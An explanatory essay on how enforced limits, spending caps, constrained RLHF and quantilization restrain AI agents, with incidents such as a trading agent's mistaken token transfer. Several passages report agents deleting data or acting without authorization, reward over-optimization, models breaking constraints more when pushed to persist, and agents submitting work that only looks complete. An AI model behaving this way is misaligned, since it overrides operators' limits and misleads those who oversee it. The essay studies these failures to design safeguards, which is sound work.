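Agents can also waste or damage things other than money. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a system, lost money or took unauthorized actions. Its totals for some categories are inconsistent, with 10 incidents of financial harm in a chart but 19 in the text, and either 69 or 65 incidents of deleted data or code. By either count, deletion was several times as common as financial harm. A spending limit can't prevent deletion, because deleting a file costs almost nothing.

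### The trading agent's mistaken transfer

On February 22, 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small gift to a stranger on X but instead sent all its holdings of one token. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) put the transfer at about $250,000, a figure that came from the agent's own account. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) valued it at $441,000.

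Nik Pash, who built the agent and writes as pashpashpash, puts the loss at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. All three figures are estimates of market value. The holding was 5% of all tokens in existence, and selling that much at once would probably have pushed the price down, so the actual loss was smaller than the higher figures suggest.

The builder, Pash, also gives a different cause. Finder and the OECD both describe the agent as misreading a request. According to Pash, the agent's previous session had crashed because a tool's name was longer than 200 characters. The new session restored the agent's habit of giving tokens to people who asked for money, but not the information that it already owned 52 million of them. Strangers had created the token in the agent's name and given it the 52 million.

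The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens for the gift, then checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent everything. Pash's explanation is more convincing than a simple misreading because it accounts for why the agent sent its entire holding, and Pash had access to the agent's records.

The $50,000 that Pash had put in the agent's wallet didn't cap what it could lose, because anyone could add to the wallet, and the tokens strangers sent were worth several times as much. A $500 limit per transfer would have blocked the mistake if the wallet software had enforced it and had a reliable price for the token. According to Finder, the builder had told the agent to "make no mistakes", but an instruction like that can't stop a transfer.

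Brokers that now let customers connect trading agents offer firmer limits. Finder reports that Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separately funded account. Coinbase also isolates the account and lets customers limit an agent's total capital, the assets it may trade and the size of each trade. Customers are still responsible for what the agent does within these limits.

### Hard caps by default

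Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services which charge by usage should, by default, stop when charges reach a set amount. Agents make it easy for inexperienced people to start programs that cost money, and an emailed warning doesn't help a customer who is asleep. Willison would still let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box.

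The main objection to a cap is that it can shut down a working business, just as a tight ad budget can stop a shop's ads on its best day. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would rather get errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

That is probably true of a personal project, but a business has to compare the bill with the cost of an outage. A shop that earns $2,000 an hour in profit would lose $16,000, more than the surprise bill, if it reached its cap at midnight and nobody raised it until 8 a.m. The shop could avoid much of this conflict by running its agents in a separate project with a low hard limit and giving its public website a higher one. Willison's default would mainly protect people who haven't thought about the choice, who are the least likely to turn on an optional limit.

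Cloud companies began to offer such limits more widely in 2026. Google Cloud introduced its spend caps in July. The caps cover only the services a customer chooses, so an agent with access to other services could still run up charges on them.

AWS announced a monthly spend limit on September 16. When a project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month. Willison had wanted this feature from AWS more than from any other company, because some people avoid AWS for personal projects for fear of the bill. At the time of his article, AWS was still releasing the feature to a limited number of customers.

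Customers must set both of these limits themselves, so neither is the default Willison proposes. Anthropic's $500 cap on its lowest tier is closer to his proposal because it applies automatically.

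## Would these limits hold for more capable agents?

Limits that a bank, an exchange or a cloud provider enforces should keep working as agents improve, because they don't depend on how an agent reasons or what it is trying to do. But they cover only what someone can count, such as dollars, orders or messages. Limits that depend on predictions, instructions or training are less secure.

### Limits enforced from outside

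A payment network declines a purchase if the price exceeds the money available, and better planning by the buyer changes neither number. The exchange that rejected Citigroup's oversized orders in 2018 didn't need to know why the firm had sent them. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash applied to every E-mini trader, however skilled.

Such a limit works only if the agent has no permission to change it and if it covers every way the agent can spend money. An agent with separate $500 limits on a card, a cloud account and a trading account can spend $1,500. Operators will probably give more accounts to more capable agents, because those agents can do more useful work with them, so the separate limits will add up to a larger total.

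Capable agents may also earn money. If an agent starts with $500 and may spend whatever it earns, the $500 doesn't cap its spending, just as the money in Lobstar Wilde's wallet didn't cap its loss. A limit on how much money can leave the account avoids this problem.

Even a perfect spending limit mainly protects the operator's money, not the databases or customers that an agent could harm.

### Harms that nobody measures

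*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a system that optimizes only some of the things people care about will eventually make them worse off. The paper describes the world as a list of quantities, such as revenue and well-being, and assumes that people want more of each. The system's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, past a certain point the system can raise one quantity only by lowering another.

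Suppose an operator cares equally about revenue *R* and users' well-being *W*, and the highest possible well-being at each level of revenue is

*W* = 10 − *R*² / 10.

Each extra unit of revenue then costs more well-being than the last. The system maximizes revenue alone.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
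| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The total rises until revenue reaches 5, because each unit of revenue reduces well-being by less than one unit. After that, each unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than one unit, but the system keeps increasing revenue because well-being isn't part of its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender as an example. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two of the four quantities the designers choose.

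The theorem assumes that the system keeps optimizing until it gets as much of its objective as it can, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough. If well-being in the table couldn't fall below zero, for example, revenue would stop at 10 and the total would be no lower than at the start. When these assumptions hold, the loss has no limit, whatever method the system uses to optimize.

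Real systems often violate these assumptions. A viewer who hates an app can delete it, which reduces revenue and so penalizes the system for going further. The theorem also doesn't show how soon harm begins. But it is a reason to distrust a good record. In this example, a recommender that can only raise revenue to 4 looks harmless, but a more capable one with the same objective could raise it to 20.

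A budget doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem already assumes limited resources. The shortage leads the system to take from well-being. A cap on revenue could help by stopping the system early. The total would be 11.6 with a cap of 8 but −10 with a cap of 20. To choose the right cap, the operator would need to know how revenue affects well-being, which the operator had failed to measure.

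### Changing the objective in time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the system from changing anything outside its objective. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the system would have to avoid affecting many things, some of them unknown.

The other remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it includes the quantities that matter most at the time. In the example, the operator would start with revenue and switch to well-being once revenue reached 5. This requires a system that gives up no more well-being than it must to gain revenue. A system that might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain could do so before the first review, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

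The system must also change things slowly enough for people to respond. Suppose the operator reviews it every week, and one week revenue is 4 and the total is 12.4. If revenue can rise by at most 1 a week, the total will be 12.5 at the next review. If revenue can rise by 10, it could reach 14 and the total could fall to 4.4.

This is a good argument for limits on speed, which software can enforce without measuring the harm. Meta's CORAL, for example, already limits how far its language model can move each setting in a cycle. But someone still has to notice the harm and act on it. Facebook took about three years after the first warning to remove the extra weight on angry reactions, and a similar delay would be more harmful with a system that could do more damage each week.

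### A fixed cap loosens as AI gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

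A $100 cap on an agent's use of AI therefore allows much more work each year than the year before. The cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, and about two years after AI first reaches that level, the cost is falling 4.7-fold a year. The table shows how much work a $100 cap would allow at each rate, valued at today's prices.

| Time from now | Costs fall 13-fold a year | Costs fall 4.7-fold a year |
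|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 | $100 |
| 1 year | $1,300 | $470 |
| 2 years | $16,900 | $2,209 |

A $100 cap would have to fall to $7.69 after one year at the 13-fold rate, and to 59 cents after two, to allow only as much work as it does today.

The rate is uncertain. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates it from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and progress was faster in mathematics than in games. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Even at the lowest of these rates, what a cap allows would roughly triple each year.

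One reply is that many operators don't keep using the same model. *The Price of Progress* reports that running frontier models has become more expensive even as the price per token has fallen. For an operator who always switches to the newest model, $100 may run out as quickly as before. But the newer agent will be able to do harder things with that money, so the cap may still allow more harm.

How much AI progress loosens a spending cap depends on what the cap is for. A $100 cap meant to limit the operator's losses still limits them to $100. AI progress also doesn't directly make advertisements or shares cheaper, so it doesn't loosen a cap on buying them in that way.

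A spending cap does loosen as calls get cheaper if the operator relies on it to limit how much an agent does. A $500 limit would have stopped the runaway accounting agent after about 150 paid calls, or about 1,950 if each call had cost a thirteenth as much. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, so the extra calls could have caused more damage for the same bill.

Operators can avoid this by limiting the actions themselves. A cap of 150 database changes allows 150 changes whatever the model costs. They can also review spending caps more often. At the 13-fold rate, a cap reset every quarter allows at most about twice the intended amount of work. Citigroup left one trading threshold unreviewed for two years after raising it. A spending cap left that long could become 169 times looser.

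### Limits built into training

Developers can also try to build a limit into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then changes the first model so that its responses get higher predicted ratings.

The reward model is a proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how training can keep raising the predicted rating after people have stopped preferring the responses. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of the model from before this stage of training. If *R* is the average predicted rating, *D* is a measure of the difference between the two models and *β* is the weight on the penalty, training maximizes

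*R* − *β* × *D*.

A high enough rating can outweigh this penalty, as it can any weighted penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that the penalty alone had not been enough to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training a model to reach a set rating and go no further. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model, in which training aims to

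minimize *D*, subject to *R* = *θ*,

where *θ* is the target rating. The method is similar to YouTube's Automated Constraint Targeting, which looks for the smallest change to the ranking that meets its floors. Here, the software makes the smallest change to the model that reaches the target. It does this by adjusting the weight on the rating during training, as Ramirez and colleagues did with their classifier.

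Suppose the quality of a model's responses improves until the predicted rating reaches 6, then declines. An ordinary training run might push the rating to 9, but one constrained to a target of 6 would stop where quality is highest.

That point is hard to find. For the 2025 version, researchers first trained models with no penalty, then compared the predicted ratings with scores from a more trusted "gold" model. A developer therefore needs a better measure of quality than the one used in training, at least for long enough to set the target. The target can also become outdated if other parts of the training change. For example, each of the updates to GPT-4o that OpenAI combined in April 2025 had looked beneficial on its own.

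Constrained training also controls only an average during training. The finished model can still break the limit in an unfamiliar situation, so the developer has to test how it behaves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fresh human judgments and deliberately difficult prompts, among other tests.

### Bounded goals over a hundred steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could pursue goals with a natural limit. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model saw the rules, everything that had happened so far and a separate score for each goal, then replied with one or two numbers.

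In one task, both models had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and they mostly succeeded. In a second task, they had to do the same for two independent quantities, and both sometimes pushed one far above its target.

In a third task, the model had to divide up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each unit added to a total earned less as that total grew, and the model lost points if the two totals diverged. The table shows how some of the failed runs ended.

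| Task | Model | Goal | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two quantities | GPT-4o mini | Keep both within 10 of the target | One was 227 above |
| Two quantities | GPT-4o mini | Keep both within 10 of the target | One was 10,978 above |
| Two totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Keep them balanced | 1,076 and 154 |
| Two totals, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Keep them balanced | 125 and 1,105 |

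The run that ended 10,978 above the target shows how the failures could grow. From step 31, GPT-4o mini added 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35 units, and by step 99 it was adding 325. Those 325 units earned 325 points, but the penalty for being so far above the target was about 110,000.

In the fourth task, the model harvested a resource that grew back. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run it repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4 units from a full stock of 20, although under the task's rules the stock would have refilled completely after a harvest of 5.

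Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these models came to resemble runaway optimizers. That description fits the ever-growing numbers, but a system maximizing its score would have stopped, because continuing lost it so many points. A simpler explanation, which they also consider, is that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent answers, for example by following 15, 20 and 25 with 30. The outcome for an operator is the same under either explanation.

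These runs were chosen to illustrate the failures, and the paper doesn't report how often each kind occurred. The models are also far behind current ones. But the failures often began after tens of sensible steps, so a short test could have missed them.

The tasks also allow a comparison between a stated goal and an enforced limit. The software running the two-totals task rejected any answer above 10 units, so even a model that ignored one total never exceeded the cap. The two-quantities task had no such cap, but with one, GPT-4o mini could have added at most 1,000 units in the whole run instead of roughly 11,000.

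### Newer tests

Newer models still have trouble keeping to limits over long tasks, though some do much better than others. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents making economic decisions, in some cases over 30 periods with rising performance targets. Every model broke some rules. As the targets rose, some agents began to break rules they had previously followed, but others continued to comply, which suggests that this failure isn't inevitable. However, 30 periods is short compared with months of use, and the long runs covered only some of the scenarios.

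The wording of a limit may also matter. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), based on 4,416 trials, found that as a conversation gets longer, models stop following prohibitions more often than they stop following rules that require an action. Most limits are prohibitions, so an operator might do better to tell an agent to check its remaining budget before every purchase than to tell it never to spend more than $500.

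Models can also fail to stop when they have done enough. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models chose settings for physics simulations, and their instructions said that every attempt added to the cost. Some models found an acceptable answer early but kept trying to find the best one. Others chose far more precision than the task required. An agent like this will tend to use its whole budget, so the operator can't assume that it will stay well below the cap.

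*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) examines what happens when agents submit work that looks complete but doesn't meet all the requirements. It identifies a pattern inside the model associated with these submissions, and reports that stating the requirements more clearly helped reduce that pattern. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that performance drops steeply as tasks get longer and involve more overall constraints. One test it covers has agents plan trips within a fixed budget and schedule, using more than 150 tool calls.

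Better training may fix much of this. For now, an operator can use ordinary software to do the counting, as Meta does with CORAL, because a short program will still count correctly after a hundred steps.

### Limits as obstacles

An agent that can reason about a limit may treat it as an obstacle to finishing its task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* that four models broke documented constraints about twice as often when developers had made them more persistent. OpenAI had a similar concern about GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorization.

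Even if a spending limit stays the same, a more capable agent could have more to gain by getting around it. If the agent can do more with each extra dollar, the limit has a higher shadow price.

Developers can put the limit where the agent has no authority to change it, and they can make stopping an acceptable result. If training gives no credit for unfinished work, an agent that stops at its budget scores the same as one that never tried. Developers can instead give credit when the agent stops, explains what remains and asks for more money.

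Whoever decides whether to grant the request shouldn't rely on the agent's account alone, because a more capable agent will probably write a more persuasive request whether or not its reasons are good. Operators can also treat repeated refusals as a warning, much as ESMA asks trading firms to treat several simultaneous soft warnings.

### Quantilization

These limits restrict what an optimizing system can use or do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit how hard such a system optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

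Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, starts with ordinary actions, such as the trading plans that human traders would write. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top 1%, instead of choosing the highest-scoring one.

Suppose there are 10,000 plans. The one with the highest expected profit would cause a crash that costs $1 million, and the others are harmless.

| How the system chooses | Chance of the dangerous plan | Expected cost |
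|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| At random from the best 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| At random from the best 1% | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| The highest-scoring plan | Certain | $1 million |

Choosing from the best 1% makes any one plan at most 100 times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans. The expected cost can therefore be at most 100 times the ordinary cost. In general, if the system chooses from the best fraction *q*,

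expected cost ≤ ordinary expected cost / *q*.

This holds for any harm that never counts as less than zero, even if nobody has thought of it or can measure it, so it solves part of the problem of omitted quantities. A spending cap can't provide this protection, because a harmful plan may cost little.

The guarantee depends on how harmful ordinary actions are. If a typical plan causes $10,000 in expected harm, a 100-fold increase allows $1 million. The guarantee also weakens over a long task if the system makes a separate random choice at each step. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance. The ordinary chance of disaster is one in a billion, but making each step 100 times as likely raises it to one in a thousand. Choosing among complete plans avoids this problem, but it requires a good collection of them.

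### Why companies don't use it directly

Companies probably have several reasons not to run their systems this way. A quantilizer gives up some performance on every decision in exchange for protection against rare disasters. Recommender teams value gains of a fraction of a percent, so a random choice among good options would look like a loss in an A/B test. The test would be unlikely to include the kind of disaster that the quantilizer is meant to prevent.

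Ordinary actions are also hard to define. A trading firm has records of past orders, but an agent doing a new kind of task may have no comparable examples. Past behavior may also be a poor standard, since ordinary practices at Knight Capital and Citigroup allowed very large losses.

Some common practices resemble quantilization. One is the RLHF penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier behavior but gives weaker protection because it restricts an average over all actions, while quantilization restricts each action separately. Choosing from the best 1% moves a system away from its ordinary behavior by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of such differences, of at most 4.6 in natural units. A model trained to stay within the same limit could still raise the chance of one particular action from one in a million to 38%, whereas a quantilizer could raise it only to one in 10,000.

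Best-of-*n* sampling comes closer. A model writes several answers, and software uses the one with the highest score. With 100 independent answers, any particular answer is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it was to be written, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a single unselected answer. This limit grows with the number of answers. If a developer spends a fixed amount on each question and the price per answer falls 13-fold in a year, the same money will buy 1,300 answers, and the limit will rise to 1,300-fold.
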